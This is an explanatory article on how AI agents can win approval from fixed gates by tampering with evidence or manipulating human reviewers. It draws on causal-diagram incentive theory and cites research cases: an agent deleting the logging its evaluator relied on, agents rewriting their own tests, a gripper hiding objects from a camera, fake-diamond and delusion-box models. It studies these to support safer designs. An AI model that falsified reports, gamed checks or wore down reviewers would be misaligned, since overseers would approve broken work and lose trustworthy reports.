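# Influencing a fixed gate through its inputs: observation tampering and reviewer manipulation

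## What a fixed gate is and what fixing it leaves open

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that takes actions towards an objective, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Developers usually place a gate on such a system, which is a check by a program, a model or a person whose verdict decides whether an action or output goes through. A gate that the agent can rewrite protects very little, so developers also try to fix the gate by putting its rule where the agent cannot change it. But a fixed gate still depends on information that the agent often helps produce. Observation tampering occurs when the agent changes the process behind that information so that the gate receives a false picture of the facts. If the gate is a person, the agent may also influence her judgement by means other than informing her, which is called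 reviewer manipulation.

Suppose a coding agent has written a change to a company's billing software, and the company merges a change only if it has a clean test report and a reviewer's approval. The task-relevant facts, S, are whether the change computes bills correctly and whether it breaks anything else. Neither the merge program nor the reviewer can observe S directly, so they rely on evidence, E, which consists of the test report, the listing of changed lines and the agent's explanation of what it did. The evidence channel, C, is whatever turns the facts into that evidence, here the test suite, the machine that runs it, the logging code and the agent's write-up. The gate then applies its rule, g, to the evidence and returns a verdict, V, to merge or not. In symbols, E = C(S) and V = g(E). With a human reviewer, the verdict also depends on H, the beliefs, attention and preferences with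 which she judges, so V = g(E, H).

### What "fixed" means

A program is fixed if nothing the agent does can change its code, thresholds or settings, whether by direct edits or through later training. Applying this definition requires deciding beforehand what belongs to the program. Suppose the merge rule is "every test in the suite must pass" and the agent may edit the suite. The rule never changes, but the agent controls what a pass means. If the test files count as part of the gate, the gate is not fixed; if they count as part of the evidence channel, it is fixed but exposed to manipulation through its inputs. Either classification works if it is used consistently.

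A model with frozen weights is fixed in nearly the same sense. The weights are the numbers set by training, and while they stay constant, the model is one function from text to verdicts, apart from any randomness in sampling. But its inputs are free text, much of it written by the agent, and freezing the weights doesn't limit what that text can say. If the model reads a record of past verdicts before each new one, that record is also input.

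A person is never fixed in this sense, because each review affects the state in which she starts the next, whereas a frozen model starts every call from the same weights. The company can settle who reviews and which checklist she follows, and it can stop the agent from replacing her or editing her instructions, but it can't keep H from changing. Reading the evidence changes her beliefs, the fortieth review of the day gets less attention than the first, and six months of faultless changes will make her trust the next one more.

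### Routes to a favourable verdict

An agent that wants a merge and has not earned it can change the gate's rule, which is parameter tampering and which fixing the gate rules out. It can also leave the rule alone and change what goes into it. (It could bypass the gate altogether by pushing code straight to the live server, but that is a problem of access control and a separate subject.)

The distinction between a gate's rule and its inputs comes from work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes inappropriate influence on the reward function from inappropriate influence on the information the function receives about the world. It analyses both with causal influence diagrams, graphs of what affects what in an agent's decision. It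 classifies corrupting human feedback as influence on the reward function whenever that feedback trains the function, because the function itself then changes. Likewise, a reviewing model that keeps learning from human labels is not a fixed gate, regardless of its file permissions.

They also left out "gaming", where an agent exploits a flaw in the rule while the evidence stays accurate. For example, if a merge rule requires tests to touch 80% of the code but doesn't require them to check anything, an agent can pass with tests that run every line and check nothing, and the coverage figure will still be accurate. Some influence on the evidence is legitimate, as when an agent fixes a bug and so turns a red test report green through S. An agent tampers when it pushes the channel outside its intended range and the report stops matching the facts.

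*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a paper on a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code, reports a real case of the input route. The researchers wanted to stop the agent from writing out imaginary tool calls. The logging code inserted special tokens whenever a real tool ran, and the detector treated any of those tokens in the model's plain text as a sign of an imitated call. One version of the agent removed the token logging, against instructions, and scored highly without solving the underlying problem. The scoring function was unchanged, but the tokens it relied on were gone. Another version in the same experiment scored 1.67 out of 2 without removing the logging, partly through a lineage that had improved it.

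### Permission and training signal

A verdict can serve as permission, which determines whether a change goes in but leaves the agent as it was. It can also serve as a training signal, when developers adjust the agent so that whatever earned approval becomes more frequent. The same approval can serve as both if the company merges the change today and trains next year's agent on this year's approvals.

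The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* shows with a worked example that the difference is large. A developer has a list of training methods, 90% of which produce a misaligned model, meaning one with aims the developer did not intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the test is used as permission, the developer runs it after training, discards any model that fails, and starts again with another method drawn at random. Of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Suppose the developer instead penalizes failing the test during training, and every misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned one that passes. Training will then probably just turn the failing model into the similar one that passes,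 and the chance of alignment stays near 10%.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule. The 10% is the post's judgement about where training would end up, and it depends on the assumption that the test is easy to circumvent. The advantage of permission also shrinks with a worse test. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, rejects the clean division because ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment, some of which are more useful in training than held in reserve.

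Even if each verdict only grants or denies permission, a series of verdicts can steer a search, which matters a good deal for agents. A developer who picks the next method by looking at earlier test results is no longer drawing at random, and neither is an agent that revises its change after each rejection and resubmits it. A gate that the same agent submits to a thousand times is therefore under quite different pressure from one used once, even if their code is identical.

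### Why designers fix gates

The gate is fixed because an agent free to edit its evaluator can raise its score without getting better. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness (the software around a model that runs its tools, memory and tests) that agents can extend. It gives the example of an agent that weakens the statement of a theorem it has to prove, or adds an assumption, and so gets a successful build "by moving the target rather than improving the system". The paper's remedy is to have someone other than the optimiser hold the specification and the criteria.

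Edits of this general kind seem to be common where agents can rewrite their harness. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to audit the published runs of five systems. It flagged at least one tampering edit in 18.3% of iterations for the least affected system, 84.6% for the most affected, and 63.1% for the Darwin Godel Machine. Some flagged edits from the first ten iterations remained in the final best agents 80 to 100 iterations later. These figures are estimates. On planted test cases, the auditor found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones, and false alarms are more likely in iterations with many edits. The category is also broad. It includes faulty records and missing components as well as altered scores, regardless of intent.

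*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games. Each run started with a weak program and a set of tests, and the model could rewrite both in each of ten rounds. The researchers then scored the final program over 30 episodes under altered game dynamics that the model had never observed. All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-assigned score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but in 15 of them the program did worse than random play. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest passed its own tests perfectly but scored 0 points, while random play gets 68.4.

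Their remedy lets the agent keep its tests, but the tests no longer decide whether a change is accepted. A fixed, hidden audit plays both the current program and the candidate, scores them b and c respectively, and accepts the candidate if c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|), where δ and ρ set how large a drop counts as noise. The agent learns only "accept" or "reject", and after a rejection the old program and old tests stay in place. On Breakout this raised the average final score for all six models tested, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0. Revealing the audit's numerical scores after a rejection gave a lower average for five of the six. This fits the point about steered search, but the spreads are wide, with three runs per model in each condition.

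Outside control may account for less of the gain than the headline result suggests. In a pilot with four models, Guo and colleagues gave every condition the same number of proposals. The average was 7.7 with no gate, 15.4 with the hidden audit, and 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests and kept the accepted version after a failure. Most of the improvement in that pilot came from not overwriting good programs. The audit also didn't always rank programs correctly. In one run, it accepted a candidate whose audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 while its score in the final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

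*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a runtime in which the improving component cannot edit its own acceptance criteria. The gate accepts a change only if it strictly improves externally verified correctness on a test suite that is not stale, has undergone adversarial testing, and can be undone in one step. On a small model, the loop raised held-out accuracy (accuracy on questions kept out of the improvement process) from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that only raised the model's stated confidence and another that lowered accuracy, and it adopted no changes on tasks that a model already solved. A program also checked the acceptance rules on all 72 possible inputs to a simplified model of the gate. Soni is the sole author and evaluated his own system, and the accuracy figure comes from one hardware run, so the results show that a fixed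 gate and real improvement can coexist but provide little evidence of how often they do.

### A limit on automated gates

Even a perfectly protected gate can't be right about everything. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no gate that always finishes can both refuse every non-improvement and accept every improvement, if proposals may depend on the gate. Say a program scores 1 if it eventually halts and prints 1, and 0 otherwise, and the current agent scores 0. Someone proposes a replacement that contains a copy of the gate. The replacement runs that copy on itself, prints 0 if the gate accepts it and prints 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts, it has let in a program that is no better. If it rejects, it has turned away an improvement. (A classical result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can refer to itself in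 this way.)

If the gate's error rate must stay below a third, adding randomness doesn't help, because an ordinary program could simulate every sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn a lot about a hidden gate from its verdicts. The theorem doesn't cover a human reviewer, since she is not a computable procedure that always halts, but that is no evidence that she does better.

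A program can meet a weaker requirement by trying every candidate, provided there are limits on the number of candidates and on the time spent generating and running each one. If improvement is measured within the time limit, the program will never return a false improvement and will find a real one whenever the batch contains one. The self-referring candidate fails here because it would have to run the whole search inside itself and would time out. Preventing proposals from depending on the gate also blocks the construction, though that alone doesn't make true quality computable. Another option is to give up one of the two guarantees. For example, a gate that requires a proof of improvement never admits a bad change but misses infinitely many good ones.

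A drawback of the time limit is that it allows drift. Moser and colleagues construct a program that can solve ten tasks but exceeds the benchmark's timeout on all of them, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five accepted updates, the benchmark score has risen to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from 10 to 5.

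The theorem is a worst-case result, and its paper describes it as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem (1953) for single proposals. It also assumes that the gate receives the candidate's complete and accurate code, which real gates do not. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), a preliminary draft with a pilot experiment, examines gates that receive less. The agent worked on an open-ended task whose real outcome came from simulated users that it could not reach. It reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured outcome stayed flat or fell in 56% of them. A strong separate judge read the full output, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, yet 44% of the cycles it accepted were regressions, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where success was visible in the output, the same judge's false acceptances fell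 to zero.

Guo and colleagues give the general reason as an inequality, α + β ≥ 1 − TV. Here α is the rate at which a gate rejects good changes, β is the rate at which it accepts bad ones, and TV, the total variation distance, measures from 0 to 1 how differently the evidence is distributed for good and bad changes. They state it for evidence that the agent can view, but it is the standard bound on telling two hypotheses apart and holds for any gate and any evidence. At TV = 0.2, at least one of the two error rates is 40% or more. If an agent can make a bad change produce the same report as a good one, it reduces TV to zero, and then no rule for reading the report does better than random guessing.

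## How a causal diagram shows an incentive to influence the evidence

Whether an agent can gain by altering a test report depends on what its actions can affect and what its objective rewards. Before training or deployment, a designer can draw both in a graph called a causal influence diagram and follow its arrows to rule out some incentives. These graphs combine influence diagrams, which decision analysts have used since the 1980s to lay out a choice and its consequences, with the causal graphs that Judea Pearl developed.

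### Nodes, arrows and interventions

The diagram has three types of node. A decision node, drawn as a square, represents a choice the agent makes. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, represents a number the agent tries to maximize on average. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, represent everything else that matters, such as the state of the code or the attention of a reviewer. Arrows connect the nodes and never form a loop.

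An arrow into a chance node or a utility node means that the node at its start can affect the node it points to. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, is an information link and shows what the agent knows when it chooses. If a coding agent reads a bug report before writing any code, an information link runs from the bug report to the agent's action. The agent's choice can depend only on the information these links show.

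*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the graph from a full model. The graph records only what can affect what. The model adds the values each node can take and how likely each value is, given the values of the nodes with arrows into it. It leaves out these probabilities for the decision node, because the agent's policy supplies them. A policy is a rule for choosing an action given what the agent knows, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility. Two companies with the same merge process share a graph, but if tampering is easy at one and hard at the other, their models differ and their optimal policies may differ too.

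An intervention sets a variable directly and disconnects it from its usual causes, so the effects spread only forwards along the arrows. If somebody overwrites a test report to read "all passed", the verdict may change, but the code still has the same bugs. A clean report produced in the usual way, by contrast, is good evidence that the code works.

### The instrumental control incentive

If we define an agent's incentives as the variables it would like to control if it could control anything, the list is too long, because it includes variables the agent can't affect. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who cares about his grass and would like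 to control the weather, but can't affect it through his decisions.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) shortens the list with the concept of an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable X if its decision can affect X and, through X, its utility.

The exact definition has to separate the decision's effect through X from its other effects. Carey and colleagues, who first published the concept under the name "control incentive", illustrate this with a lecturer who cares about test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects the results both directly and through attendance. We can isolate the effect through attendance by supposing that the lecture stays offline but attendance is what it would have been if the lecture had gone online. The test results in this case are a nested counterfactual, because one hypothetical value (attendance under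 the other decision) is used inside another hypothetical.

In general, let d be some alternative decision and X(d) the value X would take if the agent chose d. Let U(X(d)) be the agent's utility if it sticks to its actual decision but X takes the value X(d). There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some decision d and some possible state k of the agent's knowledge satisfy

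𝔼[U(X(d)) | k] ≠ 𝔼[U | k],

where 𝔼 is the expected value under that policy. The condition is "not equal" rather than "greater than", so it also covers an agent whose best course is to keep X as it is. In statistics, the difference between the two sides is the natural indirect effect of the decision through X.

Designers rarely need to calculate this, because they can check the graph instead. *Agent Incentives* proves, and *MONA* (2025) restates, that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point forwards) leads from the decision through X to a utility node.

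A graph admits an incentive if some choice of numbers for the graph produces that incentive. This requires a path, but the actual numbers may not produce the incentive even when a path exists. For instance, an arrow from evidence to verdict only allows the verdict to depend on the evidence, and a gate that approves everything gives the same verdict whatever the evidence. A diagram can therefore establish that an instrumental goal is absent but not that it is present, as Everitt and colleagues stress in their paper on reward tampering.

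The test covers one decision, but a coding agent may take hundreds of steps before it submits anything. One remedy is to let the decision node represent the agent's whole policy instead of a single action. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, describes using this approach to study how agents respond when a user interrupts them or overrides their actions.

### The gate as a diagram

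In the billing example, the agent's action A is the decision node and its utility U is the utility node. The chance nodes are the facts S, the channel C, the evidence E, the verdict V and the gate's parameters θ. The arrows are A → S, A → C, S → E, C → E, E → V, θ → V and V → U. The gate is fixed, so no arrow runs from A to θ.

The agent can influence U along two paths. On the path A → S → E → V → U, it repairs the code, the tests pass because the code works, and the gate approves. On the path A → C → E → V → U, it changes what the tests report and can leave the code broken. It can do this by falsifying a report or hiding an observation, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) counts both as input tampering.

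The path test allows for an incentive to influence S, C, E and V, but rules out one to influence θ because no path leads there from A. If the agent could edit the gate, the diagram would also contain an arrow A → θ, creating the path A → θ → V → U, which represents parameter tampering. Fixing the gate removes only the arrow A → θ from that diagram.

Everitt and colleagues draw reinforcement learning diagrams with the same structure, with a separate path for each of their two kinds of reward tampering. They would like the agent to use the path through the state of the world, because the user gets value from the state and rarely from the parameters.

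The absence of an arrow from A to θ is an assumption about the company's systems, and the diagram can't verify it. A laxer rule would still benefit the agent if it could get one, since θ affects U. Everitt and colleagues (2019) note that if such a model is exactly right, the agent can do nothing about the variable, just as people can do nothing about gravity. But models are often only approximate. In their example, the game *Super Mario*, the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, an ability that a designer is unlikely to have drawn as an arrow. A variable that the agent would like to control but supposedly can't is therefore a good place to look for arrows that were wrongly left out.

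If the agent knows the gate's rule, the diagram has an information link from θ to A, and an optimal agent may adapt its work to the thresholds. Hiding the rule, as in the hidden audit that Guo and colleagues tested on Atari programs, removes that link. It leaves A → C and every other arrow out of A in place, so the path test gives the same result. Hiding the rule can still make tampering harder, because the agent has to guess which evidence will satisfy the gate, but this changes only the numbers in the model, which the path test doesn't use.

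An agent often uses the evidence too, which can discourage it from tampering. Everitt and colleagues show that if every path from a variable to the agent's utility passes through the agent's own later actions, its only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. For example, a test run that the agent keeps to itself matters only through what the agent does next, so faking it would achieve nothing. Once the gate receives the same run, a second path leads from the run to the verdict, and the agent gains from a clean result as well as from an accurate one. If the agent can keep a private copy of the true results and send the gate something else, it loses nothing by tampering, so its net incentive to tamper is stronger.

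### When a person gives the verdict

For a human reviewer, the node H goes between E and V, and a new arrow runs from A to H. H here is the reviewer's state after she has read the evidence, which is why E reaches V only through it. The paths from the agent's action to approval are now

- A → S → E → H → V → U, where the code is good and the evidence convinces her of it;
- A → C → E → H → V → U, where the evidence convinces her of something false;
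- A → H → V → U, where the agent affects her judgement directly.

The arrow A → H covers very different kinds of influence on the reviewer. An agent might teach her how the billing module works, so that she can judge this change and later ones better. It might also send her thirty trivial requests before the one that matters, so that she is tired when she reaches it. The same arrow represents both, and the path test admits an incentive on H in either case. Separating them requires a definition of manipulation to decide which influences on a reviewer are legitimate, and the diagram doesn't supply one.

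Because the reviewer's trust carries over between reviews, an agent with a stake in later verdicts has a reason to cultivate that trust. How far ahead this incentive reaches depends on the agent's objective. *MONA* studies a training method that rewards each step separately and includes an overseer's approval of that step in the reward. It proves, by checking which directed paths exist in the causal diagram, that such an agent has a control incentive on the state its action produces and on that step's rewards, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on all of them. For the gate, this means that an agent with no stake in future verdicts has no incentive to shape the reviewer for future reviews. The agent still has a control incentive on the current step's approval, so the result doesn't rule out an incentive to influence the evidence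 for that step or the reviewer's present judgement.

### Why the path through the evidence has to stay

Tampering and honest work both affect the verdict through E, so cutting the path at E would block both. If the verdict did not depend on the evidence, there would be no reason to tamper or to fix the code.

Most other cuts also block the honest path. If the agent's utility didn't depend on the verdict (no V → U), approval would give it no reason to do anything. If the facts didn't affect the evidence (no S → E), the report would be worthless. If the agent's action didn't affect the facts (no A → S), it couldn't do the job. Only cutting A → C leaves the honest path open. The agent can then still earn approval by writing good code, but not through a false report.

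Even this cut may be broader than necessary, because the relation between the evidence and the facts varies somewhat in normal operation. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that turns its head, which changes what its camera shows without any tampering. A coding agent that writes a useful new test likewise changes C. The designer therefore aims to remove only the part of A → C that takes the channel outside its intended range and, if a person reviews the work, the illegitimate part of A → H. A designer can remove all of A → C by putting the tests and logs out of the agent's reach, but then the agent can't add useful new tests. Removing all of A → H is hardly possible while the reviewer interacts with the agent.

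A question-answering system is an easier case, which Everitt and colleagues analyse in the 2019 paper. Suppose the system earns reward for correct predictions, and people read its predictions and act on them. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. The path from the system's answer, through the world, to its reward gives it an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

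Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle proposal removes this incentive with a coin flip after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is fixed at zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the true outcome and rewards the system for accuracy. The system can't increase its reward by using its answer to influence the world, because the answer can earn a reward only when nobody reads it. The system still has a reason to be accurate, because the comparison doesn't depend on anyone acting on the answer.

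That works because the unwanted path uses an arrow from the answer to the world, which the useful path doesn't need. At a gate, the wanted and unwanted paths merge at E and are identical from there to U. Any cut that separates them has to come before E, where one path runs from the agent's action through the facts and the other runs through the channel.

### A worked example

Invented payoffs make the comparison concrete. Approval is worth 10 to the billing agent. Honest work costs 3 and produces a sound change and a clean report with probability 0.9. Otherwise the tests fail and the gate rejects the change. The agent can also do nothing, which costs nothing and earns nothing. Its remaining option is to skip the work and alter the report, which costs 1 and makes the report come back clean whatever the state of the code. (The costs add an arrow to the diagram that runs straight from A to U.)

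| Option | Cost | Chance of approval | Expected utility | Expected utility computed with the unaltered channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 3 | 0.9 | 6 | 6 |
| No work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No work, altered report | 1 | 1 | 9 | −1 |

Honest work is worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, altering the report without doing the work is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and doing both is worth 10 − 3 − 1 = 6. The agent therefore does best by only altering the report, even though the gate's rule is unchanged and the gate applies it correctly every time.

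The last column uses a different objective. It computes the agent's utility from the verdict the gate would have given if the agent had left the channel alone. An unaltered report would show that there is no sound change, so the imagined verdict is a rejection and the agent has spent 1 for nothing. Altering is now worth −1, and honest work wins at 6. (*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* generalises this idea to objectives that count only the effects of an action along chosen paths.)

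We can apply the formal definition to the same numbers. Under the ordinary objective, the optimal decision is to alter the report, which gives a utility of 9. To test for an incentive on the channel C, we keep that decision and its cost but set C to "unaltered", the state it would have had under honest work. The report is then no longer clean, the gate rejects, and utility falls to −1. Because the utility changes, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on C.

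The same test can be applied to S. The agent still alters the report, but the code is given the state that honest work would have produced. The altered report comes back clean either way, so utility stays at 9, as it does if the code is given the state that idleness would have left. The agent therefore has no incentive on S, because the graph contains the path A → S → E → V → U but the numbers in this example produce no incentive along it. The company wanted the agent to have this incentive, but an agent that can make any code look clean has no reason to care whether the code works.

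When the objective uses the unaltered channel, that reason returns. Honest work is now optimal, with a utility of 6, and utility would be −3 if the code were in the state that idleness would have left. Under both objectives, however, the agent has an incentive to influence E. The agent that tampers and the agent that works both depend on a clean report, so an incentive to influence the evidence doesn't by itself count against a design. The diagram can distinguish the two agents only if it includes C as a separate node.

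An incentive on C doesn't mean that the best policy is to tamper, either. Suppose altering the report lowers the agent's utility by 5 instead of 1. Tampering then yields 5, while honest work yields 6. The incentive remains by the formal definition, because an agent that did the honest work and also had the altered channel without that loss would get 7, as the altered report would cover the one time in ten when its work fails. Whether real agents act on the incentives a model predicts is a separate, empirical question.

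Better detection also works by changing the numbers. If the original tampering cost of 1 applies but the gate spots and rejects an altered report with probability q, altering is worth 10(1 − q) − 1, which falls below 6 once q exceeds 0.3. A fairly poor detector is therefore enough to make honest work the better choice in this example, but the arrow from A to C is still there. If a later agent conceals its changes well enough to push q below 0.3, tampering becomes optimal again even though the gate hasn't changed. Removing the arrow would end this reliance on keeping q above a threshold.

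### Influence without an incentive

An agent can also influence a variable when it has no instrumental reason to. A coding agent that runs short of disk space might clear a directory to finish its build, deleting the logs that the gate reads in the process. The evidence is then wrong, even though the agent gained nothing from the logs being missing. *Agent Incentives* changed the term "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish control as a means from control as a side effect.

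The change was a response to Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*, which also raised a harder problem. Carey and colleagues had proposed a recommender system that chooses posts by predicting what a user would click on if her opinions hadn't changed. In the diagram, this removes the arrow from her changed opinions to the system's utility, which removes the incentive to change them. Armstrong and Gorman ask how a system could learn what she would click on in that imaginary case.

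Their example is a mobile game that picks a new player's opponent and earns money when she buys equipment. She starts out knowing that a longsword and an expensive mace are equally good. If she loses to a strong opponent with a mace, she comes to overrate maces and also starts to learn how to fight with one. The designers tell the system to predict purchases as if her ranking of the weapons had stayed the same. But in all the data, the changed ranking and the new skill occur together, so the system may attribute her purchase to the skill, which fits the data just as well. If it does, assuming the old ranking doesn't change the prediction, and the system keeps matching new players with mace wielders.

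The figure of −1 in the worked example depends on the same kind of prediction, because a person or model has to work out what the gate would have decided if the agent had altered nothing. Suppose that, in the records used for this prediction, every altered report came with a long and confident summary from the agent. A model could then attribute the approvals to the summaries. It would predict approval even with the channel restored, so altering the report would still be calculated as worth 9. One of the paper's authors agreed, in a reply to the post, that influence on a variable is especially likely when that variable and the utility are statistically dependent. Armstrong answered that the danger goes further, because the agent can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

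## Observation tampering, or changing what the gate sees

The arrow from an agent's action to the evidence channel covers both useful new tests and forged reports, so the diagram doesn't show which changes to the channel count as tampering. To define tampering, Everitt and colleagues write the evidence as O(S; Θ), where S is the task-relevant facts, O is the process that produces the evidence, and Θ describes how the evidence depends on the facts. (This Θ is different from the lower-case θ in the causal diagrams, which stood for the gate's own parameters.) The designer expects Θ to stay within some range, and an agent tampers if it moves Θ outside that range.

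In the billing example, while Θ is in its intended range, a faulty change produces a failing report, except when a test is unreliable. If the agent edits the logging code so that every report comes back clean, the report no longer depends on the billing code. Everitt and colleagues define this dependence loosely, by how intervening on the facts would affect the evidence. A bug added to the billing code just before the tests ran would have changed the report under the original logging but not under the edited logging.

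### Why only task-relevant facts count

Suppose Θ described how a camera image depends on the complete state of the world. If an agent holds a photograph in front of the lens, the image still shows whatever is in front of the lens, so this relation hasn't changed and the agent's action would not count as tampering under the definition. But the image no longer depends on what is in the room behind the photograph, which the camera was meant to show.

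*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) recounts a similar case, a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The image no longer distinguished a grasped object from an untouched one, even though the camera worked and nobody had forged the image.

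*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) uses a thought experiment with the same structure. A box displays a number, a camera reads it, and the agent receives the reading as its reward. As long as nothing blocks the view, the two numbers agree, so the agent can't tell which of them its reward follows. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. After that, it would try to raise the number the camera reads, whatever the box displays. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the thought experiment for general readers.

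A designer can't inspect Θ as easily as the gate's rule, because Θ relates evidence to the world. She can test the rule by giving it any input and reading the verdict. Everitt and colleagues point out that to test Θ the same way, she would have to put the world into one state after another and observe the resulting evidence.

Other authors call this kind of influence measurement tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes an AI system that manipulates several measurements at once to create the illusion of good results. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines measurement tampering as interference with sensors or data collection. It associates this tampering mainly with systems that act in the physical world, and associates coding assistants with direct changes to the reward function. The coding agent in the *Darwin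 Godel Machine* experiment doesn't fit that division, because it removed the logging that its evaluator relied on and left the scoring function unchanged.

### The fake-diamond gridworld

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the definition with a gridworld, a board of square tiles where a simulated agent moves one tile at a time. The agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area. The agent and the reward rule receive the same picture, which shows only the four tiles above and to the right of the agent. The reward depends on the number of diamonds in the most recent picture of the goal area.

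Two special tiles let the agent change Θ. Each time the agent steps on the first tile, a fake diamond appears in one of the four positions in the picture. The second tile adds a fake rock in the same way. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent walks, like pictures taped to the camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

The board contains one real diamond, which the agent could deliver by stepping up and then right. It earns more by stepping on the first special tile until all four positions show a diamond and then walking to the goal area. The rule always counts the diamonds in the picture correctly, but the picture would show four diamonds in the goal area even if the area were empty.

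The fakes are also reversible. This matters for Bill Hibbard's proposed remedy, which bases reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. Since the real scene can become visible again, an agent trying to predict future pictures has a reason to keep track of where the real diamond is.

In this example, the designers marked the tiles that change Θ and declared every use of them out of range, but real evidence channels have no such markings.

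### Hard cases

A robot that turns its head stays within the intended range, but turning a camera that people installed to watch a loading bay toward the wall would be tampering, even though the movement is the same. The gripper is harder to classify because it has to move through the camera's view to do its job. The designer would have to specify how much of the object it may hide, and for how long.

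Tidying a log is harmless if the agent only deletes duplicate lines, because the shorter log gives the gate the same information. Deleting warnings is outside almost any range a designer would choose, because it makes a faulty change look sound. Deleting timestamps is a less clear case, because the merge program may ignore them today, but a reviewer who later investigates a slow payment run might need them. The designer has to decide whether the range protects only what the gate now uses or also what someone might want to check.

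An agent can also mislead without writing anything false. For example, if it leaves a failed test of the refund code out of its report, every remaining line is true, but the report reads the same as it would if the refund code worked. The omission is tampering if the gate treats the report as complete.

If the company asks only for the agent's best run, the agent may leave out the others, but the gate should give the result less weight. Suppose a faulty change passes an unreliable test 30% of the time. Over five independent runs, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The gate can allow for this if the result is labeled as the best of five, but will badly overrate the result if it treats it as a single run.

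The choice of tests works similarly. If the company prescribes a test suite, replacing it with easier tests is tampering. If the company lets the agent choose, picking only tests it expects to pass is gaming, because the choice is within the intended range and the evidence accurately shows that those tests passed. The fault lies in the rule, which accepts a set of tests the agent selected itself.

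Everitt and colleagues also use "gaming" in a wider sense that includes tampering. Under the rule "no test may fail", an agent that submits a new module with no tests is gaming in the narrower sense, because the report that no test failed is correct. An agent that deletes an existing failing test changes the channel, which is tampering unless the test was obsolete and the company lets agents remove such tests.

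These classifications depend on what people intended, and they may never have decided. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) concede in *REALab*, a paper on simulating tampering, that tampering can be tricky to define precisely even though intuitions about particular cases are clear. A company can avoid some of the difficulty by writing down what is allowed before the agent starts, including which files the agent may edit, whether a report must list every run, and who may retire a test. Otherwise an auditor has to guess what the company would have allowed.

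### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) introduced an early formal model of an agent that falsifies its own observations. In the model, a "delusion box" sits between the environment and the agent. If the environment sends an observation o, the agent receives d(o), where d is any function the agent chooses. At first d leaves observations unchanged.

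They then considered four idealised agents that plan optimally and differ only in what they value. The reinforcement-learning agent values a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observation. Let p be the probability it assigns to the existence of the box, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. Programming the box to output a constant reward of 1 is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), which generously assumes a reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

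p > 1/(2 − r).

For r = 0.5 the threshold is two thirds, and for r = 0.9 it is about 0.91. An agent that does well without the box needs more confidence in it, but can gain that confidence. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) restates the argument and notes that exploration can bring p arbitrarily close to 1.

An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations also uses the box, because the box lets it produce the right observations sooner than acting on the world would. An agent that values correct predictions uses the box to give itself a predictable sequence of observations. But an agent that values knowledge of its environment has no reason to keep using the box, because it gives the agent no information about the world outside.

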